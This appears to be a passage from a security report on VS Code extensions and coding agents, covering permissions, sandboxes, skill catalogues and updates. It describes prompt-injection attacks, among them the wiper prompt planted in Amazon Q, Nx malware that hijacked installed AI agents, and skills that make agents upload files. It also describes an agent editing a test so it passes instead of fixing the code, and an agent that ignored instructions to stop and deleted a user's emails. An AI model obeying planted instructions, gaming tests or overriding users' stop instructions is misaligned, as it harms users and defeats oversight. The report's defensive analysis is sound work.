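If the record also included each package's hash, Cursor could regularly compare its cache with those hashes, and researchers could quickly check where a suspicious copy came from. A log can also alert a publisher to a release that nobody on the team planned, as an ordinary email did for Nx Console. The alert comes only after publication, though, and someone has to be watching for it.

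### Malware with a valid signature

Signatures cannot detect a harmful package published through the normal process. The Eclipse Foundation confirmed that attackers used leaked tokens to publish on Open VSX in October 2025. The registry had no cryptographic way to distinguish their uploads from legitimate ones. The malicious Nx Console release passed Microsoft's signing checks, and the malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance.

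Requiring a publisher signature would make some of these attacks harder, because a stolen upload token would no longer be enough to publish a release. But if the publisher keeps the private key in the same build system as the token, an attacker who controls that system can use both. Keeping the key on a hardware device that a person must touch for each release would be safer, though a tired maintainer could still approve the wrong package.

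Authors will also lose keys, and lone authors will have nobody else who can sign. A marketplace needs a way to replace a key, but an attacker who has taken over an account will try to use it. The marketplace should take the same precautions with a new key as with a change of owner. Popular coding agents are again the best place to start. For small extensions, the marketplace's own signature, checked by default in every editor, would already stop a swapped copy like the one in Cursor's cache.

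## Declaring and enforcing permissions

A signature lets an editor confirm who approved an extension, but it does not limit what the extension does once it runs. Permissions enforced from outside the extension can set that limit, which reduces the harm from a malicious update or from a legitimate agent that follows planted instructions.

### How browsers limit extensions

A Chrome or Firefox extension lists the permissions it needs in its manifest, such as reading the user's open tabs or changing pages on a named website. The browser provides these capabilities through its own programming interfaces and rejects requests that the manifest does not cover. An extension with access only to example.org cannot read the user's webmail.

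According to Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, users see a warning at installation, when the extension requests an optional permission, when an update needs more permissions than before, and on the extension's details page. If an update requires a new permission that the user has not granted, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the permission. When Lobanov (2025) asked in *Extension new permissions* which additions cause a prompt, Oliver Dunk replied that most permissions with a warning do, unless the user has already accepted something broader.

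Since version 127, Firefox has shown users which websites an extension wants to access when they install it, but it does not show websites that a later update adds, according to MDN, Mozilla's reference site for web developers.

Extensions can also request a permission while they are running. MDN's example is a map extension, which is still useful to someone who refuses to share their location. If the installation screen offered only "accept all" or "cancel", that person would have to share their location or go without the extension.

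Enforcement doesn't stop developers from requesting more access than they need. Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions* describes an extension that changes a page's colours for colour-blind users. Its developer could request permanent access to every website, or use the activeTab permission, which covers only the page the user is on. The extension would work the same for users either way. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) cites nine papers that found phone apps also requesting permissions unrelated to their main function.

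Since November 3, 2025, Firefox has required developers of new extensions to state in the manifest whether the extension collects or sends personal data, and to enter "none" if it doesn't, according to Mozilla's *Announcing data collection consent changes for new Firefox extensions* (2025). Firefox shows the answer beside the permissions at installation. Mozilla's *Firefox built-in consent for data collection and transmission* explains that developers can mark a type of data as optional or required, and that users must accept the required collection to use the extension.

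### Why VS Code has no equivalent

VS Code extensions run with the user's own permissions and share one process, the extension host, so the editor would have to separate them before it could give them different permissions. Otherwise, a word counter could use the permissions granted to a coding agent in the same process.

Users have wanted a change for years. In the June 2018 *Extension Permissions, Security Sandboxing & Update Management Proposal*, PowerWeb5 asked Microsoft to handle extension permissions as browsers do. Each extension would list its permissions, users would approve the risky ones at installation and again when an update added more, and the editor would switch off the most dangerous ones by default. An extension that starts other programs might have to name those programs in advance.

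The first detailed reply, from a contributor called yume-chan, raised two objections that still matter. Chrome warns users that an extension can read their data but not what it will do with the data, so they are responsible for a decision they can't make well. A permission system would also need a sandbox, which VS Code didn't have. Building one would take months, partly because many extensions start outside programs written in other languages. Yume-chan suggested that permissions for reading files, writing files and connecting to the network would cover most of the danger.

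In July 2024 another commenter pointed out that Microsoft's roadmap only mentioned "exploring sandboxing scenarios". The request was still open in January 2025. In June 2026 InfoQ quoted readers who responded to the new two-hour update delay by again asking for sandboxed extensions with explicit permissions.

Microsoft has instead worked on helping users choose extensions, with plans for better publisher profiles, reputation indicators and review systems (Microsoft, 2025). These might steer someone away from a bad extension, but they would not restrict one already installed. Compatibility is probably as much of an obstacle to adding restrictions as effort is, because developers have written tens of thousands of extensions expecting them to have access to the whole machine.

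### What Workspace Trust can and cannot stop

VS Code has Workspace Trust because a project folder can contain instructions that make the editor run programs, so a developer who downloads a stranger's code might run malware just by working on it. The editor asks whether the user trusts the folder's authors because it cannot determine whether the code is malicious (VS Code, 2021).

New folders now open in Restricted Mode, the state in which Workspace Trust holds back agents and the terminal. According to VS Code's *Workspace Trust*, this mode also disables extensions whose authors have not declared support for it. VS Code's guide for extension authors lets them declare full, limited or no support. With limited support, the extension turns off its own risky features in Restricted Mode. The built-in PHP extension, for example, lets only trusted folders choose which program checks the code, because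 a malicious project could name a harmful one.

This system relies on the author's honesty. A malicious author can declare full support, and the editor will load the extension in Restricted Mode, where nothing prevents its code from accessing the user's files. Even an extension that the editor disables in unfamiliar folders will start when the user opens a trusted one, and the editor treats a window with no folder open as trusted by default.

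Honest authors can also get the declaration wrong. *Vulnerability in Visual Studio Code Go extension* (Shoemaker, 2025) announced a fix to the extension for the Go programming language, which had behaved incorrectly in Restricted Mode and could have run untrusted code. The fixed version no longer runs in that mode.

Restricted Mode protects against planted instructions in an unfamiliar project because agents won't run there. But a developer who wants an agent's help has to trust the folder first. The developer is asked whether they trust the project's authors, and the agent may then read web pages and bug reports by people the developer never considered.

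Visual Studio Magazine (February 2026) reported that a VS Code team member, responding to attacks through malicious projects, argued that an editor of this kind inherently runs code, and that turning off automatic tasks would still leave users exposed once they trusted a malicious folder. He is right, and this is a good argument for limits that still apply after the user grants trust.

### Do people read permission screens?

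Android phones once showed each app's permissions before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory. Only 17% of each group paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. In the laboratory, 42% did not know that the permission screens existed. The survey asked each person what three permission warnings allowed, and 3% answered all three questions correctly.

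Still, one in five laboratory participants could describe cancelling an installation because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues suggest that this minority could protect everyone else by mentioning problems in reviews. A public manifest would help in the same way, because security researchers and scanners can read it even if most users don't.

Asking for permission after installation gives people more context. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, recorded when apps used protected data on 36 people's phones, then asked them about it. At least 80% would have blocked at least one request, and on average participants considered more than a third of requests invasive. The same people would have accepted everything on an installation screen.

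Asking once and remembering the answer is better, but *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) estimates that it still goes against the user's wishes about one time in seven, because people's answers depend on what an app is doing at the time. The "always allow" button in a coding agent has the same weakness. A developer who permits a command while fixing a test has also permitted it an hour later, when the agent may be following somebody else's instructions.

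Cao and colleagues followed 1,719 people in ten countries and regions for 30 days on their own phones and recorded about 36,000 permission decisions. People were more than twice as likely to deny a request they did not expect. They denied 15.4% of requests that came without an explanation and 7.1% of those that had one. The difference remained after controlling for other factors, but it does not show that explanations led to better decisions. Earlier research cited in the paper found that many apps' explanations were wrong. An attacker can also write a convincing explanation, so the editor should describe a request based on the action itself and not display the agent's account of it.

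### How developers answer a coding agent

Coding agents can ask for permission dozens of times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they look at plans more closely.

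Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which judges each action before the agent takes it, blocked 89% of the same commands.

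Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier, and the testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers protecting their own computers might do better. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline within a session, and independent surveys also suggest that many developers click through permission prompts.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. This share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files, at 21%, and highest for using the internet, outside services or connected tools, at 36%.

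Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which was not a significant difference. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%), and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, so the true rates could be higher.

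Developers have firm limits in principle, but those who skim permission requests cannot reliably keep to them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it administrator rights. But only 47.7% believed that they read requests carefully, and a third had become less careful over time.

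The wording of permission prompts makes this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking for permission, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" sees a routine command but authorises whatever code is in that file.

#### Rules written in advance

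Users could avoid many prompts by setting rules beforehand, but they seem reluctant to commit to them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested such rules with 113 people who were not software professionals. They supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. One group set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

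People who set permission rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who approved each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Developers might write better rules, but Anthropic's figures are not encouraging. Nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules covered any Python or Node program, which in effect allows everything.

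#### Handing the decision to a classifier

Since August 14, 2026, a classifier has approved and blocked actions by default in new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's subscription plans. It reviews actions better than a tired person does, but it still lets some dangerous commands through. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with attacks designed to defeat it. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

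In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could not easily inspect or control. They also examined 21 proposed permission systems, none of which fully combined low user effort, formally precise rules, and enforcement that does not depend on an AI model's judgement.

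### What an agent's manifest should contain

An agent's manifest should cover the commands it may run, the folders it may read and change, the servers it may contact, the credentials it may use, the tools it may load, when it must ask the user, and what it sends to the company that runs its AI model. The table gives an example manifest for an imaginary agent called Test Fixer, which repairs failing tests in JavaScript projects.

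| Line in the manifest | What it allows | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| `read: project folder, except .env` | Opening the project's code and tests | Opening login keys, other projects or the project's password file |
| `write: src, tests` | Editing code and tests | Changing editor settings, build scripts or Git's configuration |
| `commands: npm test, git diff` | Running the tests and listing changes | Starting any other program directly, including one that publishes code |
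| `network: api.model.example` | Contacting the model provider | Contacting any other server |
| `network on request: registry.npmjs.org` | Downloading a library after the user agrees | Downloading one without asking |
| `credentials: model key` | Using one key for the AI service | Using GitHub tokens or cloud logins |
| `tools: built-in only` | Using the tools in the reviewed package | Loading skills or MCP servers after installation |
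| `approval: ask outside these limits` | Working without prompts inside the limits | Going beyond any line without the user's consent |
| `data sent: requests, project code, test results` | Sending these to the model provider | Sending other data, although software cannot fully check this |

The commands line restricts Test Fixer less than it appears to, because Test Fixer can run any code by adding it to a test and running that test. The file and network lines still hold if the operating system applies them to every program that the tests start. The ban on changing settings and build scripts also matters, because the developer might later run those files outside the agent's limits.

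The network line also leaves a way to leak the project. An attacker could open an account with the same model provider and plant instructions that make the agent upload the project to that account, using the attacker's key. The editor could prevent this by keeping the user's key outside the agent, adding it to each request itself, and removing any other key. Test Fixer also couldn't leak the user's key, because it would never hold it.

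One drawback of these limits is that the agent would have to ask for the password file when a project's tests need it. A new permission added in an update should also require consent, as it does in Chrome. Otherwise, an attacker could publish a version whose manifest requests more permissions.

### Will every agent request everything?

Test Fixer is easy to confine because it does one job, but developers expect a general agent such as Cline to install libraries, start servers, search the web and work on any project. Cline's publisher would have good reason to request access to every command, folder and server, and users would probably accept, as Android users did.

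That is a fair prediction for commands, but folders and credentials are different. An agent that can work on any project doesn't need access to every project at once. The manifest can set the maximum access an agent may request, and the editor can start each session with access only to the current folder. The agent can then request more for a particular task, as browser extensions do with optional permissions.

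Running an agent in an operating system sandbox or a container makes broad permission to run commands much less dangerous. In a sandbox, the operating system checks each attempt to open a file or connect to a server, and the same limits apply to any program the agent starts. A container gives the agent a separate set of files, which includes only the folders the user chooses to share. The agent can run any command there, but it can't read the user's login keys unless the user has shared the folder that holds them.

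In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of developers were more willing to grant a permission in an isolated environment, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear boundaries. Brandes treats reducing the authority of outside software as an alternative to stronger controls on it. On his scale, a program running in a sandbox without sensitive credentials scores 1, and an ordinary editor extension scores 2.

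Isolation helps less when the task itself is dangerous. If a developer asks an agent to change a live cloud service, the agent needs access to that service, and it can do damage without leaving the sandbox. Short-lived credentials that cover only the task would limit the damage. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure, although its own experiment shows how easily such reviews can fail. A short list of consequential changes would be easier to review than a long series of commands.

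A manifest would be useful to a marketplace even if it requested everything. The marketplace could send agents that request access to the whole home folder or to all servers to the slower human review proposed earlier, and exempt publishers who accept narrower limits. This would give publishers a reason to request less.

### Sandboxes in current coding agents

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex offer sandboxes, and GitHub Copilot's agent in VS Code can run terminal commands in one. The agent runs commands inside the sandbox without asking and requests permission to go beyond it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cuts permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

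A developer who used to see 100 prompts would now see 16. This is much more convenient, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stops. Fewer prompts also wouldn't make people reliable reviewers, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even when they were fresh. The security comes from the sandbox's boundary, so it depends on where the user or vendor sets that boundary.

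Tools also tend to loosen sandbox limits for convenience. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because users have to configure it for each new capability. A June 2026 changelog from GitHub describes one solution. When a sandboxed command in VS Code needs the network, the editor automatically retries it with broader network access and keeps the file protections. But a command that tries to send the project's code to a stranger also needs the network, so if the editor retries without asking the user, the network limit offers little protection against code theft.

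VS Code also lets users choose how much an agent may do alone. According to GitHub (2026), the options are Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot, in which the agent approves its own actions until the task is complete. Autopilot is much safer in a sandbox than on a developer's ordinary account, so editors should require a sandbox before offering it.

Coverage is still uneven. NT Compatible's *Visual Studio Code 1.112 brings agent permissions and integrated browser debugging improvements* reports that VS Code can restrict the file access of local MCP servers on macOS and Linux, which leaves out Windows. Some developers in the 2018 discussion protected themselves by running the editor's extensions in a container and filtering its network traffic, but a marketplace can't expect most users to have the skill and patience for that.

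The most serious gap is that these sandboxes confine the commands an agent runs but not the extension that contains the agent. A sandbox around Claude Code's commands would not have stopped the altered copy in Cursor's cache, because the attacker's code ran outside the sandbox. If an extension is responsible for setting up its own sandbox, it can also skip that step, much as a malicious extension can ignore Restricted Mode.

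The editor therefore has to start the extension inside the limits. A limit on file access would have stopped the altered copy from adding the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for remote login, and the malicious Nx Console release from reading private keys elsewhere on the computer. VS Code could now do this more easily, because since version 1.129 it has been able to run agents such as Copilot, Claude and Codex in a separate process, which is much easier to confine than the shared extension host.

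### Which declarations are enforced

Users need to know whether a line in a manifest is enforced or is only the author's promise. The table groups the declarations in this section by what happens if the author is dishonest.

| Declaration | What holds the software to it | If the author lies |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome and Firefox permissions | The browser | The browser refuses the action |
| Firefox's statement about personal data | Mozilla's policies and review | The data may leave before anyone notices |
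| Support for VS Code's Restricted Mode | The extension's own code | The extension runs anyway |
| File and network limits on an agent's commands | The operating system or container | The system refuses the action, if the extension has switched the sandbox on |
| An agent's promise to ask first | The agent's own code and model | The action goes ahead |

Software whose developer declares its permissions honestly can still exceed them, because text instructions can influence a model's behaviour but cannot guarantee it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her inbox and ignore her instructions to stop.

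Publishers' promises about data are still worth collecting because they give reviewers something to test. In the counterfeit listings on Open VSX last August, researchers showed that a claim was false by comparing the description with the code. No browser or editor can reliably tell whether a message to a model provider contains a customer's name, so these promises depend on honesty, review and penalties. Marketplaces should display them separately from enforced limits, under a label such as "the publisher says", so that users don't mistake one for the other.

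Marketplaces can require a permissions manifest, but only the editor can enforce it. Until editors do, an extension's page should state plainly that the extension has full access to the user's account, whatever permissions its author lists. Once an editor can enforce limits on file and network access, the marketplace could require them for new coding agents and give existing extensions longer to adapt. Mozilla introduced its data declaration this way, requiring it only for new extensions.

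## Instructions and tools an agent loads after installation

Test Fixer's manifest allowed it to use only the tools in its reviewed package. A general coding agent would lose much of its value under that limit, because it depends on text and tools it loads after installation. The marketplace approves the package before the agent loads any of them.

### One package, two results

Suppose Test Fixer is also allowed to contact its publisher's server. A shop's test expects an order to cost £10, but the shop's code charges £12. Test Fixer fetches its system prompt (the publisher's standing instructions to the model) from the server, sends it to the model with the failing test, and makes whatever edit the model returns. On Monday the prompt is "Correct the code and leave the tests alone", and the agent corrects the price. On Tuesday the publisher changes the prompt to "Make the tests pass as quickly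 as possible", and the agent edits the test to expect £12, so the test passes but customers still pay too much.

The package has the same hash and valid signature on both days. The manifest allows both edits because it lets the agent change code and tests.

Other people supply instructions too. Many projects contain rule files that describe how an agent should work there, and anyone who can edit the project can edit these files. Skills add instructions for particular tasks. An MCP server provides tools and their descriptions, and if it runs on its operator's machines, the operator can change both at any time.

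Any of this text can carry a prompt injection, as web pages and command output can. A package review cannot rule that out, because most of the text is created after the review.

### Destructive instructions in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Its VS Code extension had nearly one million installs in July 2025 (TechRadar, *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*). The source code was public on GitHub, and AWS's build service ran automatically when outsiders proposed changes. According to AWS (2025), an attacker used this to extract the token that gave the build service access to the code. The token had more permissions than it needed, and on July 13 the attacker used it to add a prompt to the extension.

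The prompt described the model as an agent with access to files and a command line. The stated goal was to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete files and cloud resources, as 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported. AWS's release process automatically included the change in version 1.84.0, which went out to users.

AWS said in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running. AWS also said that no customers had lost data, McLaughlin reported for The Information. According to SC Media, the hacker claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose to see whether AWS would admit to poor security. Both accounts could be true, since the deliberate defect might well have been the syntax error. Either way, the defect prevented the harm, since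 no check had stopped the code.

AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version. It published its security notice on the evening of July 23, hours after 404 Media's article and ten days after the attacker changed the code. McLaughlin concluded that AWS had failed the hacker's test.

The destructive part of this attack was a paragraph of English inside the package, so a marketplace could have read it. A reviewer could have seen the problem by comparing the new version's prompts with the previous version's, without knowing any programming. Few updates change an extension's prompts this drastically, so a language model could probably do the first comparison and pass worrying changes to a person.

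### Malware that used the victim's own agents

On August 26, 2025, attackers stole the token for publishing Nx's packages on npm and released malicious versions. These stayed up for about four hours, nine months before the attack on Nx Console. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the packages searched a developer's computer for sensitive data as soon as the developer installed them. They also tried to use AI tools already on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini, and then posted the results in a public GitHub repository.

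The attackers tried to use an agent that the victim had already installed, signed in to and trusted, so they did not need to supply one or get one past a marketplace's review. Strumpflohner does not report how often this worked. Requiring a person to approve each action would have made the attack harder, provided that the program starting the agent could not turn the requirement off.

The packages lacked provenance, so Nx's maintainers knew that their build system had not produced them, but npm still let people install them. Nx then adopted trusted publishing and manual approval for its npm packages. It also made Nx Console check provenance when the extension runs the latest version of Nx. Nx Console is therefore an example of a reviewed extension that runs code from outside its package.

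### What researchers found in skill catalogues

Skills arrived in Claude Code in October 2025, and catalogues of them grew quickly. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills that December from two catalogues, skills.rest and SkillsMP. They removed duplicates, very short skills and others they could not use, which left 31,132 to analyse. They scanned these for risky patterns, then had a language model judge the flagged skills.

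The researchers found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the skills. On 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, 86.7% of the ones the system flagged were vulnerable, and the system found 82.5% of all the vulnerable ones. The study used "vulnerability" broadly, to cover deliberate malware, careless code and risky habits such as not fixing the version of an outside library. The researchers considered the patterns in 5.2% of the skills strongly suggestive of malice, but that figure probably includes many legitimate security-testing tools, which have to do dangerous things.

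Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate malice from carelessness by running the skills. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, they collected 98,380 skills from the same two catalogues in January 2026. Scans for suspicious patterns left 4,287 candidates. They ran each one in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and watched for behaviour such as sending the fake keys to a stranger. This left 762 skills, which two researchers reviewed independently. The reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total, and the catalogues have since removed all of them.

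One publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills, impersonating different brands. All 85 contained the same 26 lines of text, so a catalogue could have caught most of the campaign by comparing new uploads with one another. Another of the 157 was a near-perfect copy of a legitimate skill for making presentations, with three added lines that made the agent upload the user's files.

The researchers found 84.2% of the vulnerabilities in the skills' instruction files and only 8.5% in executable code. A scanner that reads only code will therefore miss most of these vulnerabilities.

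The count of 157 could be too low, because each test lasted only 60 seconds and, in a sample of the unconfirmed candidates, 93.2% contained triggers that the test had not set off. The researchers did not establish how many of those triggers would have done harm, but the true total could run into the thousands. The count could also be too high. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, re-examined the 157 and confirmed only 95 as malicious, classifying 34 as harmless and the rest as risky or unclear.

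The share of malicious skills can also rise sharply when attackers target a catalogue. Koi audited ClawHub, the catalogue for the AI assistant OpenClaw, and found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, *ClawHub Security Signals*, 2026). *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes similar bulk uploads, with attackers republishing one malicious skill under new names and accounts. A cap on how many skills a new account can publish would be little burden to honest authors.

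#### Flaws in honest skills

Honest skill authors' mistakes can matter because an agent may pass a stranger's text into their code. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026. Among the skills whose outside libraries they could identify, 49.6% used a version with a known vulnerability, but an agent's input could reach the vulnerable part in only 3.0% of the affected skills. The skill authors' own code was more dangerous. The researchers confirmed 315 skills in which an agent's input could run as a command, and they successfully exploited 21 of the 22 such flaws they tried in a sandbox.

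They also gave a live agent 200 flagged skills and planted instructions in the material it was reading. The agent ran the planted code in 48.5% of cases, almost always in its own command line before the skill had started. The code reached a flaw in the skill in only 5.0%. Fixing every skill would therefore have left most of these attacks working, and the agent's publisher would have to prevent those.

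### What the catalogues check now

The table draws on Yang and colleagues, Koc and colleagues, and Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*.

| Catalogue | Where the user's copy comes from | Automated checks |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | ClawHub's own servers | Antivirus engines, its own rules, and scanners from NVIDIA and Tencent |
| skills.sh | GitHub | Scanners from Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket |
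| SkillsDirectory | Mostly GitHub | More than 50 rules of its own |
| SkillsMP | GitHub | None |
| skills.rest | GitHub | None |

ClawHub also uses a language model to assess the scanners' findings and give a verdict. On May 31, 2026, it rated 61.9% of 67,453 skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, say "suspicious" means a user should look more closely before trusting the skill. The three scanners they compared rarely agreed, and 81.9% of the skills that received any warning were flagged by only one of them.

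NVIDIA's scanner advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues collected, which is too many for people to take the warning seriously. The most accurate scanner that any of the catalogues uses missed 4.9% of malicious skills in tests and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. If 157 in 98,380 skills are malicious, a scanner with those error rates would flag more than a hundred harmless skills for each malicious one.

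Comparing flagged skills with the GitHub projects they came from helps reduce these false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues did this for 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill, and only 15 still looked suspicious. An attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill, so the check is better at clearing honest authors than at catching careful attackers. It costs about one cent per skill, which any catalogue could afford.

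The researchers also found a weakness in catalogues that link to skills on GitHub. If a developer renames a GitHub account, somebody else may be able to register the old name and put a different skill at the same address. This could have happened to 121 skills, one of which had 2,032 downloads. ClawHub avoids the problem by storing its own copies of skills.

Catalogues of MCP servers have a similar problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite early research that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers and misleading tool descriptions in 5.5%. The operator of a remote server can also change a description after a catalogue has checked and listed it. The agent should save the description that the user approved and ask for approval again if it changes.

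### Chrome's ban on remotely hosted code

Chrome already restricts what an extension can load after review. Under Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3*, the rules for the current extension format, reviewers must be able to work out everything an extension does from the code its developer submits. An extension may download data, such as images or a list of features to switch on, but that data must not contain logic. Google allows exceptions for two of Chrome's programming interfaces and for isolated pages that cannot use the extension's powers. According to a reply in the developer forum thread *Serious Issues with MV3 Restrictions*, the ban exists because some extensions were running code that had never gone through the store's review.

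Prompts are hard to classify under Google's ban on remotely hosted code. Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* defines such code as something the browser executes, and excludes data. The browser does not execute a prompt, so a prompt seems to be data. But Google also forbids extensions from including an interpreter that runs complex commands from a remote source, even if the commands arrive as data. An agent that downloads instructions and carries them out comes close to that description. Google's *Extensions and AI* states that AI models are not remotely hosted code, which suggests that Google reads the ban on interpreters less broadly than its wording allows.

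Since August 1, 2026, Chrome's store has also banned extensions designed to get around the safety limits of AI services (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). The ban depends on what an extension is designed to do, so it would not apply to an ordinary agent that received a bad prompt.

The ban would suit editor marketplaces if, like Apple's limit on downloaded code, it covered programs that the extension itself downloads. Extending it to all instructions would make coding agents useless, because they have to read a project to work on it. But the publisher's prompts are part of the product, and the publisher can submit them for review like any other part.

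### Rules for instructions and tools

#### Version-pinned prompts

A marketplace could require every system prompt to have a version number and a public hash. The editor would then refuse any prompt not on the marketplace's record. The publisher could still issue a new prompt at any time, but could not secretly send one customer a different prompt from everyone else. Researchers could also see what had changed on the day an agent began to misbehave.

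Pinning doesn't keep an agent's behaviour completely constant. The publisher can replace the model behind the same prompt, and the same model can respond differently to the same request. Pinning would not have stopped the Amazon Q attack either, because the destructive prompt was in the official package.

#### A declared list of outside sources

Each agent could list the servers that supply its prompts, skills and tools. Reviewers could compare the list with the agent's behaviour during a test run, and an undeclared source would be a good reason to reject the agent. The list would be easy to write, but it would not cover the content those servers send. A GitHub address would still be on the list after a stranger had taken it over. An agent that searches the web would have to list "any site" for web pages, so the list is useful mainly for sources that the publisher chooses.

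#### Signed skills

A signature on each skill would let the agent refuse an altered or replaced copy, including one at a hijacked GitHub address. As of mid-2026, ClawHub had proposed signing but not introduced it. The publisher of the 85 impostors could have signed them all, but their shared key would have let a catalogue that identified one remove the rest at once.

A signature should cover the whole folder, including the instruction file. The agent should keep using the version the user installed until the user or the catalogue approves a newer one.

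#### Review of default settings

A non-malicious agent can still be dangerous because of how its publisher has configured it. *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (AWS, 2025) describes prompt injection problems in AWS's coding tools that could let some commands run without a person's confirmation. *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (AWS, June 2026) disclosed that Amazon Q could automatically run commands from a project's configuration files once the user had trusted the folder. AWS fixed that flaw, but many users would not have expected that trusting a folder would let Amazon Q run whatever commands it contained.

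Marketplaces could test a new agent with its default settings on a project that contains harmless planted instructions, and repeat the test after major updates. They could refuse any agent that runs commands from a project file without asking, or that lets another program turn off its approval prompts. This rule seems the most useful of the four against prompt injection, because it tests the agent that will read the injected text. An agent could pass the test and still follow a differently worded instruction, so it would also need a sandbox.

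### Why instructions need to change

Publishers can reasonably object that agents are useful because their instructions change constantly. Rule files let the same agent follow the conventions of many projects, and it can learn from web pages about a library released after its model was trained. When a new prompt causes trouble, as Test Fixer's did on Tuesday, the publisher can revert it within minutes, while a correction that had to pass review might take a day. Reviewing every instruction also looks impossible, since SkillsMP alone lists over four million skill files.

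This is a good argument against requiring approval for every change of wording, but a weaker one for letting new wording give the agent new permissions. A rule file can teach an agent a project's conventions without giving it access to another server, and a skill that needs the user's email can request access to it. Editors could let instructions change freely as long as the agent's enforced permissions stay the same.

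That would not have prevented Tuesday's mistake. Test Fixer stayed within its permissions when it changed the test to expect £12, and only someone who read the edit would have noticed that customers were still paying too much.

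## Automatic updates

An agent also changes whenever its publisher releases a new version of the package. Editors and browsers usually install new versions without prompting the user, so both security fixes and hijacked releases reach people who never think about updates.

### How a new version spreads

Each editor periodically requests the latest version number of every installed extension from the marketplace, which does not send out new versions on its own. If that number is higher than the installed one, the editor downloads the new package. Chrome and Firefox also poll for updates, Chrome every few hours and Firefox about once a day.

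A takeover therefore spreads much faster than a counterfeit extension, which has to attract each victim separately. VS Code's publisher-trust prompt does not slow a takeover, because updates do not trigger the prompt again.

Hsu reports that Microsoft counted only 28 installs of the malicious Nx Console version and that Open VSX counted 41 downloads from 21 internet addresses. Nx's own analytics recorded about 6,000 activations, or times that the extension started. One computer can produce several activations, which may explain some of the gap, but Hsu thinks that Microsoft's figure may also leave out updates. If it does, most victims probably received the malware without clicking anything.

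### Delays before installation

Sixteen days after that attack, Microsoft released VS Code 1.123 with its two-hour delay. Users can still install a new version immediately by clicking Update, and the extension's details page shows when the editor will install it, according to The Hacker News. Two weeks later, version 1.125 added a setting for the length of the delay, according to Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.125* (2026). That version also stopped updating disabled extensions until the user turns them on again. Administrators can fix the number of hours for a whole company, according to Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies*.

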